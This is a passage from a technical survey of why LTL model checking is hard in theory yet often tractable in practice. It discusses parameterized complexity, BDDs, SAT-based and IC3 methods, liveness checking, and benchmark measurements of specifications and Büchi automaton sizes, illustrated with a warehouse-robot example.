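Adding an LTL formula does not change the difficulty if its length also counts as a parameter. The formula's automaton joins the product as one more component, with up to 2^O(|φ|) states, so the problem again becomes one of reachability. The problem remains hard even for very limited formulas. Demri and colleagues considered formulas that contain only propositions, X and "or", which can express only that a proposition is true after one of a few given numbers of steps. Deciding whether some run satisfies such a formula, with both k and the formula's length as parameters,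 is complete for W[1], the lowest class that parameterized complexity treats as intractable. Reachability is hard for AW[SAT], a much higher class.

This is strong evidence against an f(k) · n^c algorithm, though not a proof. Such an algorithm would make every problem in the classes up to AW[SAT] tractable, which most complexity theorists do not expect. As with the exponential in the formula, a proof that no such algorithm exists would also show that P and PSPACE differ. The exponential time hypothesis implies that W[1]-complete problems are intractable, so its refutation in October 2026, which Voss reports, removes one reason to believe that they are. But no known argument turns a faster algorithm for 3-SAT into an f(k) · n^c algorithm for those problems.

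For the related problem of testing whether two products of k components are bisimilar, Demri and colleagues rule out an f(k) · n^c algorithm without any complexity assumption. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every step of the other, now and at all later points. The problem is complete for XP, the class of problems solvable in time n^g(k) for some function g, and XP is provably larger than the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems.

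Demri and colleagues conclude that their results are evidence against tractable algorithms for products of components, even if k varies much less than the components' sizes. The results concern how the worst case grows. A system with two or three components can still be easy to check, because n² or n³ may be small enough to be practical.

### When the formula and the loop-free paths are short

De Haan and Szeider take the length of the formula as the parameter. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable when the model is given explicitly. Changing only the form of the model, from explicit to compact, makes the problem PSPACE-hard even at a fixed formula length, by the result for Gp.

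They then ask what would make the compact problem easier. The proof for Gp relies on an exponentially long run without repeated states, so they consider models where every loop-free path is short (polynomial in the length of the description). They also lower their target from a fast algorithm to an efficient translation into propositional satisfiability (SAT), for which practical solvers are often very effective.

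| Temporal operators in the formula | No limit on loop-free paths | Short loop-free paths |
|---|---|---|
| F and G only | PSPACE-complete | coNP-complete |
| F and G with X, U or both | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The table gives the worst case for formulas of fixed length. Short paths help with Gp because any reachable bad state can be reached by a loop-free path, and a short path is a certificate that an algorithm can check quickly. De Haan and Szeider extend this to all formulas with only F and G, using an earlier result about counterexamples that consist of a path followed by a loop. A checker only has to consider such counterexamples up to a length equal to that of the longest loop-free path times a factor that depends only on the formula.

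LTL model checking is still coNP-hard when no loop-free path in the model has more than two steps. Given a propositional formula ψ, one can build such a model that picks any assignment in its first step and enters a marked state in the next if the assignment satisfies ψ. The property "the marked state never occurs" then holds exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable.

With X in the formula, short loop-free paths no longer help, because a counterexample may have to visit the same states many times. De Haan and Szeider prove this with a tree whose transitions go both down and up, and in which each level sets one variable of a quantified Boolean formula. A loop-free path can at most climb from one leaf and descend to another, so with 21 variables it has at most 42 steps. An LTL formula of constant size forces the run to explore both branches where the variable has "for all", and to choose one where it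 has "for some". If the quantifiers alternate, starting and ending with "for all", then 11 of the variables have "for all", and the run must visit 2^11 = 2,048 leaves. X makes this possible because it lets the formula control each next step of the run. If the formula may use U but not X, the model can include a bit that flips at every step, and the formula can then use U to express "next" as the point where the bit flips.

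The response formula contains only F and G, so it belongs in the easier row. But the warehouse has long loop-free paths. Robot 1 can go almost all the way round its loop before each step robot 2 takes, and so on through the other robots, which advance like the digits of an odometer. If each robot passes straight through the corridor without stopping, the path visits at least 9^k different states. With six robots, that is at least 531,441 of the 885,735 states.

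For the safety property that two robots are never in the corridor at once, this overstates the difficulty. Every reachable state of the warehouse is at most 9k steps from the start, or 180 steps with 20 robots, because the robots can go to their places one after another, and a robot that has to end up in the corridor can go last. A model can therefore have very long loop-free paths even though a short path leads to every state, and finding a violation of Gp requires only the short paths.

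### No compact data structure works for every set of states

A model checker can avoid listing states individually by representing a whole set of them compactly. A common choice is a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the variables, in which branches can share parts. In practice, BDDs sometimes become exponentially large, which raises the question of whether a better data structure would prevent this.

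Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf, in *The size of BDDs and other data structures*, show that no data structure can do so for all models and formulas. They consider the set of initial states from which some run eventually makes a given condition true. The result holds under these conditions:

- Given the data structure and a state, an algorithm can check in polynomial time whether the state belongs to the set.
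- The description of the model is a list of modules with local and shared variables. The modules may move all together or one at a time.
- The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. This hierarchy is a series of classes between P and PSPACE, whose levels correspond to quantified Boolean formulas with a fixed number of switches between "for some" and "for all".

Most complexity theorists consider a collapse very unlikely. The result holds however long the data structure takes to build, so even unlimited computing time would not make it small.

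Their proof uses planning problems, in which operators change yes-or-no facts and the aim is to make one particular fact true. For n facts, they build a single model that contains every possible operator with at most two preconditions and two effects. The number of these operators grows only as n^4. Each operator also has a switch, an extra fact that must be true before the operator can be used. No operator can change a switch, so the initial state determines which operators are available.

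The set of successful initial states for this one model therefore contains the answers to all planning problems of this kind with n facts. A small data structure with fast lookup for this set would answer each of them in polynomial time. Since these planning problems are PSPACE-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The temporal formula in the proof is always F p₁, so, as with Gp, the difficulty comes entirely from the model.

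For some functions, a lower bound on BDD size can be proved without any assumption. Ferrara and colleagues cite integer multiplication, whose BDDs grow exponentially. This bound is more certain than their own result but narrower, because it covers only one function and one kind of diagram, while theirs also covers data structures not yet invented.

The result also limits what preprocessing can achieve. An engineer who checks many requirements against the same system might want to convert the model once into a form that makes every later check fast. The full state graph is one such form, but it may be exponentially large. Ferrara and colleagues show that the problem remains as hard as PSPACE even if the engineer can preprocess both the model and the formula, as long as the result has polynomial size and the initial state is given only after preprocessing.

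Some sets can still have small representations, and the number of states in a set is a poor guide to whether it has one. The reachable states of the 20-robot warehouse are exactly the combinations with at most one robot in the corridor. A diagram can branch on the position of each robot in turn, keeping track only of whether an earlier robot was in the corridor. It needs one decision node for the first robot and two for each of the others, so 39 decision nodes with ten branches each represent all 3.9 × 10^19 states.

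## The view that worst-case bounds say little about running time

According to the fourth view, real systems are often like the 20-robot warehouse, whose enormous graph has a very small decision diagram. The bounds that are exponential in the size of the formula and of the model's description are upper limits, and designed systems tend to have regularities that keep a good tool far below them. Sebastiani, Tonetta and Vardi note in *Symbolic Systems, Explicit Properties* that translating formulas into automata rarely produces exponential growth in practice. The hardness proofs are consistent with this view, because they use models and formulas built to simulate arbitrary Turing machines.

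The argument for this view relies on several methods that reduce the computation due to either the formula or the model. Each method fails on some inputs.

### Turning the formula into extra bits of the model

The textbook construction for G(request → F grant) lists 11 consistent sets and ends with 22 automaton states. Clarke and colleagues avoid listing any states. They add one Boolean variable to the model for each temporal operator in the formula, and the variable predicts what will hold at the next position of the run. The negated formula F(request ∧ ¬F grant) contains two temporal operators, so it needs two variables:

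- u predicts that F grant will hold at the next position.
- v predicts that the whole negated formula will hold at the next position.

Write f for "F grant holds now" and n for "the negated formula holds now". Both follow from the current labels and the predictions:

f = grant ∨ u

n = (request ∧ ¬f) ∨ v

Two rules join the model's transition relation and force the predictions to be correct one step later, where a prime again marks the next value:

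u ↔ f′ and v ↔ n′

A run could still keep the prediction f true forever without ever producing a grant. Two fairness conditions exclude this by requiring that grant ∨ ¬f and (request ∧ ¬f) ∨ ¬n each hold infinitely often. The model violates the response formula exactly when some run starts with n true and meets both conditions.

In the run where robot 1 drives to the corridor and waits there forever, f is always false and n is always true. The first condition holds throughout, and the second holds from the moment robot 1 arrives, so the run is a counterexample. If robot 1 kept getting through, f would always be true. Then n could stay true only because v kept postponing the unanswered request, and the second condition would never hold.

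The variables request, grant, u and v have 16 combinations, more than the 11 consistent sets, but the checker never lists them. It receives only two more bits and two more rules. A formula with 50 temporal operators adds 50 bits, which could multiply the number of states by 2^50. The encoding therefore moves the exponential growth from the formula to the model, and the running time depends on how well the search handles the larger model.

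When Clarke and colleagues checked their mutual exclusion circuit and arbiter, the response formula quadrupled the number of reachable states, as expected from two extra bits.

| Circuit and requirement | Reachable states | Largest number of diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion, 10 cells, safety | 146 billion | 55,141 | 23 minutes |
| Mutual exclusion, 7 cells, safety | 164 million | 33,310 | 5.5 minutes |
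| Mutual exclusion, 7 cells, response | 327 million | 263,380 | 53 hours |
| Bus arbiter, 12 cells, response | 1.6 billion | 10,052 | 1.7 seconds |

The number of states is a poor predictor of checking time. The arbiter has five times as many states as the seven-cell mutual exclusion circuit, but checking it against the same kind of requirement was about 110,000 times faster. Using LTL instead of CTL added little time by comparison, although the response requirement took up to about three times as long to check, which exceeds the twofold limit given in the paper's summary.

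Sebastiani and colleagues improved on this encoding by keeping the system symbolic but translating the formula into an explicit automaton first. On models of a gas station and a stack, the purely symbolic encoding was always slower. A translator can simplify the automaton and delete states from which no run is accepting, while the symbolic encoding keeps every combination of its variables.

### Searching whole sets of states at once

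The experiments on the two circuits used binary decision diagrams to handle the size of the model. The checker represents both sets of states and the transition relation as diagrams, so a single operation computes the successors of an entire set. It starts with the initial states and adds successors until no new states appear.

For the 20-robot warehouse this takes about 180 rounds, because every reachable state is at most 180 steps from the start. The intermediate diagrams also stay small. After i rounds, the set contains the permissible states in which the robots' distances from their parking places add up to at most i steps. If a diagram tests the robots one by one, its nodes only have to distinguish which robot is being tested, the total distance so far, and whether a robot is in the corridor, so it needs at most 20 × 181 × 2 = 7,240 decision nodes.

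Checking a response requirement takes a further calculation. The standard method, due to Emerson and Lei, keeps a set of candidate states from which a fair run might start. For each fairness condition, it removes the candidates that cannot reach a state satisfying the condition by moving only through other candidates. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking. The requirement fails if an initial state with n true is still in the set.

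In 1992, Burch, Clarke and others published a paper on this kind of model checking with "10^20 states and beyond" in its title. At the time, explicit search could handle perhaps millions of states. The 20-robot warehouse has close to 10^20.

The method fails when the diagrams become large, and their size can depend on the order in which they read the variables. To test whether two 80-bit states are equal, a diagram that reads the bits in matching pairs needs about 240 nodes. One that reads all of one state before the other needs about 10^24, because it has to distinguish every possible value of the first state. For some systems nobody has found a good order. In *Antichains*, De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues encoded a version of the bakery protocol, in which processes take numbered tickets before they enter a critical section. Going from two processes to four increased the number of variables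 from 42 to 91 and the number of diagram nodes from 7,750 to more than 20 million.

### Why a SAT solver finds bugs more easily than it proves their absence

Bounded model checking looks for a counterexample of a fixed length k. It makes k + 1 copies of the state variables, s₀ to s_k, and asks a SAT solver to satisfy

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(s_{k−1}, s_k) ∧ ¬P(s_k)

In this formula, I describes the initial states, T the transitions and P the condition that should always hold. A satisfying assignment is a run that breaks the requirement. For a response formula, the last part instead requires s_k to equal an earlier state and each fairness condition to hold somewhere on the loop between them.

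With 20 robots, robot 1 needs at most 8 steps to reach the corridor, and robot 2 then completes a lap in 10. A state takes 80 bits, plus one bit each for u and v, so 19 copies of the state need 1,558 variables. The solver can find the starving run by choosing values for these variables and working out the consequences, without listing any of the 3.9 × 10^19 states.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver has ruled out only counterexamples of length k, and a proof also has to exclude longer ones. In the warehouse, 180 steps are enough to reach any state, but the checker would have to establish that figure first. It could use the length of the longest loop-free path as a safe limit, but with 20 robots that path visits at least 9^20 states, more than 10^19.

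One way around this is k-induction, which *Pono 2.0* (Perez-Lopez, Chien and colleagues, 2026) describes as an extension of bounded model checking. It also checks, without reference to the initial states, whether k consecutive states that satisfy P can lead to one that violates it. If they cannot, and no violation occurs in the first k steps, P always holds. If they can, the result is inconclusive, because those k states may be unreachable.

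The property "two robots are never in the corridor at once" needs only k = 1. A robot enters only when the corridor is empty, so a state with at most one robot inside always leads to another such state. A query with two copies of the state, 160 bits in total, proves the property for the whole warehouse.

### Finding an invariant automatically

That proof works because the property is an inductive invariant, meaning that it holds at the start and no transition leads from a state where it holds to one where it fails. Most properties are not inductive by themselves. Suppose the robots enforce the corridor rule with a shared flag, which a robot sets on entering and clears on leaving. A state with robot 1 inside and the flag clear satisfies the property, but robot 2 could enter at the next step. This state is unreachable, but the one-step query does not exclude it.

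The IC3 algorithm searches for the missing facts. It maintains a series of sets that contain all states reachable within one step, two steps and so on, and may also contain unreachable states. When it finds a state in one of these sets that leads to a violation, it uses a SAT solver to check whether any state in the preceding set leads to it in one step. If so, it examines that predecessor in the same way, and a chain back to an initial state is a counterexample. Otherwise it removes the state, along with as many similar ones as it can. Here the positions of the other robots don't matter, so it can drop them and derive the general rule that the flag is set whenever robot 1 is inside. The search ends with a proof when two neighbouring sets become equal.

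With 20 robots, 20 such rules and the original property together form an inductive invariant. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that each query involves only one step of the model and typically takes milliseconds. The total time depends mostly on how many rules the proof needs, so a huge model with a short invariant can be easy to check.

IC3 performs badly when no invariant can be written as a short list of rules over the state variables. Su and colleagues report that their tool, which works on single bits, is inefficient on arithmetic and cannot handle models with arrays.

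### Checking liveness with a safety checker

IC3 proves safety properties, but response is a liveness property. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) reduces liveness checking to safety checking by adding a second copy of the state variables to the model. At some point during a run, the model may save its current state in this copy as the possible start of a loop. Extra bits record which fairness conditions have held since then. A state is "bad" if it equals the saved state and all those bits are set, so a bad state is reachable exactly when a fair loop exists.

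In the warehouse, the model can save the state when robot 1 is waiting and robot 2 is parked. Ten steps later, robot 2 is parked again, both fairness conditions have held, and the run has reached a bad state.

A state of n bits grows to 2n + 1 bits, plus the bits for the conditions. For a simple liveness property, a model with |S| states grows to 2|S|(|S| + 1) states. With six robots, the model would have about 1.6 trillion states instead of 885,735, which would make an explicit search impractical. The running time of a search with decision diagrams depends more on the number of rounds, which Biere and colleagues prove grows only in proportion to the longest distance between two states of the original model.

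They measured the effect on a protocol that FireWire devices use to elect a leader. The translated problem took 3.5 to 6 times as long as ordinary liveness checking on correct versions, and 1.6 to 3.1 times as long on faulty ones. Squaring the number of possible states therefore had a modest effect on running time. However, each fairness condition adds another bit, and Biere and colleagues expect the method to be practical for explicit search only when there are few conditions. A counter that checks the conditions in turn needs fewer bits but may not give the shortest counterexample.

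Xia, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Avoiding the Shoals*, avoid the second copy altogether. Their algorithm, rlive, looks for a run on which the automaton's green light comes on infinitely often:

1. It asks a safety checker for a path from an initial state to a state where the light is on.
2. From the successors of that state, it asks for a path to another state where the light is on, and continues in this way. If the same state turns up twice, the path between the two visits is a loop and the requirement fails.
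3. If the light can never come on again, the safety checker returns an invariant that contains everything reachable from there. Xia and colleagues call this set a shoal. No counterexample can pass through it.
4. The algorithm blocks the shoal, returns to the previous state where the light was on, and tries another way forward.

The requirement holds once the initial states can no longer reach a usable state where the light is on. In the warehouse version where robots take turns, the other robots can delay robot 1 only for a limited time, so every such chain ends.

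The method works well when each shoal removes many states, but the proof that rlive terminates does not guarantee this. The proof relies on there being finitely many states where the light is on, and in the worst case the algorithm may have to rule them out one by one. On 223 hardware benchmarks, rlive solved 159 within an hour each, compared with 139 for the method that copies the state. *Certifying rlive* (Sindoni, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) reports that the shoals are also enough to construct a proof that a separate program can check.

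### Removing orderings and details from the model

When components move one at a time, much of the graph represents different orders of independent steps. If 20 robots each take one step away from the corridor, they can do so in 20! orders, which together pass through 2^20 = 1,048,576 states and all end in the same state. Partial-order reduction explores only one of these orders, which passes through 21 states.

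This is safe only if the steps do not enable or disable one another and do not change the propositions in the formula. The formula should not contain the operator X, because the reduction changes how many steps lie between two events. The search must also not postpone a step forever. The method saves little where components interact constantly, as at the mouth of the corridor, and nothing in a circuit where all parts move together on a clock.

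Abstraction instead removes details from the model, leaving a smaller one that allows all the original behaviour and possibly more. Any property that holds for all runs of the smaller model therefore also holds for all runs of the original. To prove that robots 1 and 2 are never in the corridor together, we can leave out the other 18 and let the model stay in the same state whenever one of them would have moved. The resulting model has 99 states. There are 190 pairs of robots, so 190 small checks prove the property for the full warehouse.

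The same abstraction fails for the response property. In the turn-taking warehouse, robot 1 always gets into the corridor eventually. In the abstract version, the forgotten robots could move forever while robot 1 waits, although in the real system they would soon be stuck behind it. So the checker reports a counterexample that cannot happen.

Perez-Lopez and colleagues describe how a tool can repair such a failure automatically. The tool tests the counterexample against the original model. If the counterexample is false, the tool restores enough detail to exclude it and starts again. For example, their model checker Pono can treat multiplication as an unspecified operation and restore the real one only where a false counterexample depends on it. If the property depends on nearly every detail, this process leads back to the original model, and the earlier rounds are wasted.

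### Keeping only the easiest obligations

In *Truly On-The-Fly LTL Model Checking*, Hammer, Knapp and Merz search directly with an alternating automaton and skip the computationally intensive conversion to a Büchi automaton. Their version of SPIN pairs each model state with the set of currently active obligations and generates these sets only when the search reaches them. For the negated response formula, the search uses only two sets, each with one obligation. The first obligation is "some request will go unanswered", which can change at a request to "no grant from now on".

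In one test, on a formula about ten dining philosophers, the translator LTL2BA needed an hour to produce a Büchi automaton, while the new method found a counterexample in about two seconds. The comparison overstates the gain in principle, because the automaton had only 12 states and a better translator could have found it quickly. A second test, with strong fairness for seven processes, is more convincing, since strong fairness can require large automata. SPIN ran out of memory compiling the automaton, while the new method finished in 25 seconds.

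The method still ran out of memory with nine processes, partly because the program writes out a list of transitions that grows exponentially. On a correct model with ten philosophers, the search itself took 624 seconds, compared with 723 for ordinary SPIN. Avoiding the automaton helps most when building it is the slowest step.

De Wulf and colleagues also discard redundant sets of obligations. If the search reaches the same model state with obligations {A} and {A, B}, it can drop {A, B}, because any run that fulfils both also fulfils A. It keeps only the minimal sets, which form an antichain, meaning that none contains another. Their full rule also compares which obligations are still waiting for an accepting state.

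This can save a lot of work with the ten assumptions F grantᵢ, which allow the same model state to occur with 1,024 sets of obligations. Once the search has reached that state with every robot having been through, it doesn't need to explore the state with the other 1,023 sets.

On a gas station with 38 customers, De Wulf and colleagues' prototype took just over 3 seconds, while the symbolic model checker NuSMV took between 233 and 418 seconds. For the fairness requirement of the bakery protocol with three processes, the prototype took 12 minutes and NuSMV took 8 hours. The prototype was slower than NuSMV on formulas that describe a binary counter. Such a formula allows only one run, so the sets of obligations are rarely comparable and the search can discard very little. In general, an antichain can be exponentially large. With 20 obligations, the 184,756 sets of exactly ten form an antichain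 because none of them contains another.

### Benchmarks and new kinds of model

These results show that predictions based on the bounds can be wrong by many orders of magnitude. An engineer cannot tell from the results whether a tool will work on a model unlike those its developers have tried. For example, Xia and colleagues took all their liveness benchmarks from competitions in 2015 and 2017, because later competitions had no liveness category.

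The ranking of tools can change between hardware and software problems. Perez-Lopez and colleagues ran Su and colleagues' rIC3 and their own Pono on 839 hardware problems, where rIC3 solved 709 and Pono 534. On 698 problems translated from a software verification competition, each solved 537. They had chosen Pono's combination of algorithms partly by testing it on earlier hardware benchmarks, so its hardware score does not reliably predict its performance on new problems.

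The best settings also vary from problem to problem. Su and colleagues let IC3 use internal signals of a circuit in its rules. With this change, it solved 12 problems that none of their other configurations could, but the total number solved fell from 606 to 564 out of 840. Developers cannot reliably tell beforehand which configuration will succeed, so they run many in parallel. If all of them time out after an hour, the engineer still does not know how much longer the problem would have taken.

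Supporters of this view can reply that the tools keep improving on problems whose worst-case complexity has not changed. Pono's first version solved 268 of the software problems, and its second solved twice as many. For familiar kinds of model, this is good evidence that engineering matters more than the bounds. But much of the gain came from techniques suited to those problems, such as abstracting arithmetic. A model with a different structure may need techniques that nobody has developed yet.

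## How large real specifications and their Büchi automata are

Whether the exponential in formula length matters in practice depends on how many states the automata for real requirements have. The number of states is easy to measure for a given formula, but it is harder to find out which formulas people check, because companies publish few of their specifications.

### What people write

For *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in the only survey of its kind they knew of. The sources included verification papers, researchers who had built or used verification tools, mailing lists and the projects of Dwyer's graduate students. The specifications covered hardware and communication protocols, control systems, avionics, user interfaces and databases. Some were in LTL and others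 in CTL or another notation, so the three researchers compared them by meaning and sorted them by hand into a few patterns. Each pattern has a scope, the part of the run where it must hold.

Of the 555 specifications, 511 (92 percent) matched a pattern. Response accounted for 245, "always p" for 119 and "never p" for 85. The scope was the whole run in 438 cases. The table lists the most common patterns with that scope. Its last column gives the number of states that are enough for a Büchi automaton for the negated formula, which is easy to work out by hand.

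| Pattern | Formula | Specifications | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | G(p → F q) | 241 | 2 |
| Universality | G p | 110 | 2 |
| Absence | G ¬p | 41 | 2 |
| Precedence | F p → (¬p U (q ∧ ¬p)) | 25 | 2 |
| Existence | F p | 12 | 1 |

These rows contain 429 specifications, 77 percent of the sample. A few are variants that need a third state, such as a response that also forbids some other event before the answer. The letters p and q can stand for long Boolean conditions, such as a comparison of two 32-bit registers. They lengthen the formula but add no states, because the automaton checks them within a single label.

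Even a formula that is hard to read can have a small automaton. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of an elevator that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the moment its doors open there. In LTL this takes 40 symbols, with five nested "until" operators. The general bound allows about 2^40 states, or a trillion. An automaton for the negation needs only eight, because it only has to track the call, then the elevator's arrivals at and departures from the floor up to the third arrival, and then the opening of the doors.

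The sample was not random. The researchers, their collaborators and their students had written 304 of the specifications, and other people had written 251. The three most common patterns were the same in both groups, and in the same order, so this probably did not distort the main result. But in the researchers' own group, the share of specifications that applied to only part of a run rose from 5 percent of the 165 written before they had the pattern system to 33 percent of the 139 written afterwards. People may therefore write simple formulas partly because complicated ones are hard to get right, and better tools could make specifications longer. About 10 of the specifications were clearly wrong.

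The survey also provides little evidence about assumptions. None of its patterns describes a requirement that holds under a list of fairness conditions. An engineer may have switched on a fairness option in the tool or built the assumption into the model, but neither would change the formula in the survey. The survey therefore supports the claim that individual requirements are simple, but it doesn't show how often engineers need ten assumptions to prove one.

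### Measured sizes

Blahoudek, Duret-Lutz and colleagues (2014), in *Is There a Best Büchi Automaton for Explicit Model Checking?*, ran several translators on 89 formulas from the literature and their negations, 178 in total, with a limit of 60 seconds per formula. The 89 formulas come from three collections, the largest of which has 55 formulas for the patterns of Dwyer and colleagues. Duret-Lutz (2017), in *Contributions to LTL and ω-Automata for Model Checking*, repeated the test with newer versions of the translators.

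| Translator | Formulas translated, 2014 | Total states, 2014 | Average | Total states, 2017 | Total time, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN's own | 161 | 1,739 | 10.8 | 1,440 (167 formulas) | 221 seconds |
| MoDeLLa | 178 | 1,297 | 7.3 | 1,244 | 18 seconds |
| LTL2BA | 178 | 1,003 | 5.6 | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| LTL3BA | 178 | 795 | 4.5 | 794 | 0.7 seconds |
| Spot | 178 | 657 | 3.7 | 666 | 1.9 seconds |

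SPIN's average is probably too favourable because it excludes the formulas that SPIN could not translate in time. All these versions are old, and the table is mainly useful for showing how much the results depend on the translator. With Spot, a typical automaton multiplies the number of model states by at most 3.7, whereas adding one robot to the warehouse multiplies it by about 9.5.

Spot produces smaller automata partly because it simplifies the formula before translation and the automaton afterwards. For example, it rewrites FFa as Fa, which saves a state. But simpler-looking formulas do not always translate better. Other researchers had suggested replacing F(φ ∧ GFψ) with Fφ ∧ GFψ, which nests its operators less deeply. Duret-Lutz found that this made Spot's translation worse, because the original formula shows that the automaton need not check GFψ until φ has held.

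The benchmark weights all formulas equally. Weighting them by their frequency in the survey would probably lower the average, because 77 percent of the surveyed specifications need only about two states. For single requirements without assumptions, this is strong evidence for Lichtenstein and Pnueli's view that the exponential dependence on formula size is acceptable.

### Why a small automaton can still mean a long search

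Blahoudek and colleagues also ran SPIN with the automata from the different translators. They used 838 tasks, of which 769 were pairs of a model and a formula from BEEM, a collection of realistic model-checking problems, and 69 were their own, about mutual exclusion protocols. Translation took less than 0.1 seconds for nearly all the tasks. They counted the transitions SPIN explored rather than use running times, because other people were using the same server and the time for a single task could vary by more than 300 percent.

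On 823 tasks, SPIN finished with at least two of the automata within 30 minutes and 20 gigabytes of memory. The largest and smallest numbers of transitions explored for a task were equal in only 35 of these tasks. The median ratio of the largest number to the smallest was 5.67 for the 731 tasks with a counterexample and 1.4 for the 92 without one. The ratio exceeded a million for some tasks in both groups.

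When a counterexample exists, much of the difference is luck. The order of the automaton's transitions affects which part of the product SPIN explores first, so SPIN may find the error at once or first search a huge region that contains none. When there is no counterexample, SPIN has to explore the whole reachable product, so the order matters much less. The ratio of 1.4 is therefore a better guide to how much extra work a poor automaton adds to a proof, although it comes from only 92 tasks.

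A smaller automaton does not always give a smaller product. Blahoudek and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately artificial model, a loop of three states in which a is always true, and two automata for GFa:

- The smaller automaton has two states. It waits for an a, moves to its accepting state, and returns to waiting at the next step, whatever it reads.
- The larger one has three states. It waits for an a, then for another a, and only then moves to its accepting state, from which it also returns to the start.

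On this model, the two-state automaton repeats every two steps and the model every three. Together they return to their starting state after six steps, so the product has six states. The three-state automaton repeats every three steps, as the model does, so its product has three states. If the model were a loop of two states instead, the smaller automaton would give two product states and the larger one six. Which automaton is better can therefore depend on the model, so no translator can find the best one from the formula alone.

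The same effect appears on a larger scale in the tests with random systems. MoDeLLa is designed to produce automata with fewer nondeterministic choices, even if this takes more states. Its automata were about 30 percent larger in total than LTL2BA's, but their products with the systems had 4.2 million transitions, compared with 5.6 million for LTL2BA (summing the median for each formula).

Even two automata of the same size can require different amounts of searching. For GFa ∧ GFb, LTL3BA and Spot each produced an automaton with three states and 12 transitions. Apart from swapping a and b, the two differed only in their initial state. Blahoudek and colleagues ran SPIN with both on a model of the bakery protocol in which neither a nor b ever occurs. SPIN stored 27.5 million states with each, but explored 95 million transitions with LTL3BA's automaton and 190 million with Spot's. Spot's automaton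 started in its accepting state, so the initial state of the product was accepting too. SPIN therefore started an inner search from there and went through the whole product again.

The order was reversed for the requirement that a process which enters its critical section infinitely often also leaves it infinitely often. SPIN explored 2.9 million transitions with Spot's automaton for the negation and 15.6 million with LTL3BA's, though both automata had three states. Spot's automaton could guess that the process would never leave again only when the process was in its critical section. LTL3BA's could guess this in almost any state of the model, which enlarged the product and started many more inner searches.

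Blahoudek and colleagues concluded that a translator should produce different automata for proving correctness and for finding bugs. Accepting states should be hard to reach when the goal is a proof, so that few inner searches start, but easy to reach and on short cycles when the goal is to find bugs. These recommendations are for SPIN's search and may not help a search based on strongly connected components.

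In the two protocol examples, the choice of automaton changed the amount of work by factors of two and five. Exponential growth in formula length does not explain either factor, since both examples use short formulas with three-state automata. For requirements like these, neither formula length nor automaton size predicts running time well.

### Where translators failed

Average automaton sizes for short formulas are a poor guide to the sizes for long ones. Rozier and Vardi (2007), in *LTL satisfiability checking*, argued that the usual test formulas were too small to challenge a translator. A real specification contains many requirements, and an engineer should check that they are consistent by testing whether their conjunction is satisfiable. A model checker can do this with the universal model described earlier.

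They ran their tests in 2006 with nine explicit translation programs, using SPIN to search the results, and with three symbolic tools that never write out an automaton state by state. Each run had four hours. The formulas were of three kinds:

| Formulas | Explicit translators | CadenceSMV and NuSMV (symbolic) |
|---|---|---|
| Random, up to three propositions | most failed before 60 symbols; Spot and LTL2BA reached 150 | passed 200 symbols in a few seconds |
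| Descriptions of an n-bit counter | generally failed before n = 10 | usually went further |
| F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ | none got past n = 10 | went well past n = 10 |

An automaton for the n-bit counter needs at least n · 2^n + 1 states, which is 2,049 for eight bits and 10,241 for ten. Most explicit tools deteriorated once their automata had more than about 1,000 states, whereas decision diagrams routinely handled hundreds of thousands of nodes.

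The conjunction of F formulas is one of the families described earlier that provably need large automata. For n = 8, Spot took 0.9 seconds to produce an automaton with 258 states and 6,817 transitions, which SPIN then took 42 seconds to analyse. Adding one more condition, for n = 9, nearly tripled the number of transitions to 20,195 and raised the number of states to 514. Spot produced this automaton in 2.9 seconds, but SPIN crashed while compiling it.

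Symbolic tools were not always better. The third, SAL-SMC, could not handle counters with more than eight bits, and Spot beat all three on one version of the counter formulas. Each explicit tool, however, gave at least one wrong answer. Rozier and Vardi considered most of the explicit tools research prototypes and only Spot to be of industrial quality.

They too found that the size of an automaton did not predict running time well. On random formulas, LTL2Buchi produced the smallest automata, but it took so long to build them that Spot and LTL2BA, which produced average-sized automata, could handle much longer formulas. A model checker that reuses one automaton for many versions of a model might still benefit from the extra time spent building a smaller one.

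These failures are twenty years old and don't show what current translators can do, but the lower bounds behind two of the three kinds of formula still hold. How much those bounds matter depends on what an engineer does with the conjunction. An engineer who wants to verify ten requirements can check them separately, so the tests make that task look harder than it is. But the requirements have to be handled together to check whether they are consistent or to use them as assumptions.

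### Specifications for synthesis

The largest collection of long formulas with recent measurements comes from reactive synthesis, which automatically constructs a controller from an LTL specification. The controller must meet all its requirements at once, usually under assumptions about its environment, so a synthesis tool may have to treat the whole specification as one formula.

Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis*, used Spot to find which of the 959 distinct formulas collected by the Synthesis Competition are obligations, with a limit of 60 seconds per formula. Obligations are Boolean combinations of safety properties and of properties that some finite stretch of a run can guarantee. They have deterministic automata that are easy to minimize.

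| Result | Formulas | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | 262 | 27.3% |
| Not an obligation | 401 | 41.8% |
| No answer | 296 | 30.9% |

Spot gave no answer when it ran out of time or hit an error, for instance because a translation needed more than 32 acceptance sets. It classified all 169 formulas in five other collections, including the 55 pattern formulas, of which 40 were obligations, and 55 formulas from a verification project called Liberouter.

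This contrast is the best recent evidence that some specifications are too large for a good translator to handle quickly. It does not show that 31 percent of the competition's formulas have unmanageable Büchi automata. To classify a formula, Spot builds a Büchi automaton for it, makes the automaton's structure deterministic, and compares the result with a second Büchi automaton for the negation. Making the structure deterministic can cause a second exponential increase in size, which ordinary model checking avoids, and some of the 296 formulas may have failed only at that stage. The competition's organizers also collect formulas to test tools, so the collection may contain more hard cases than an engineer would meet.

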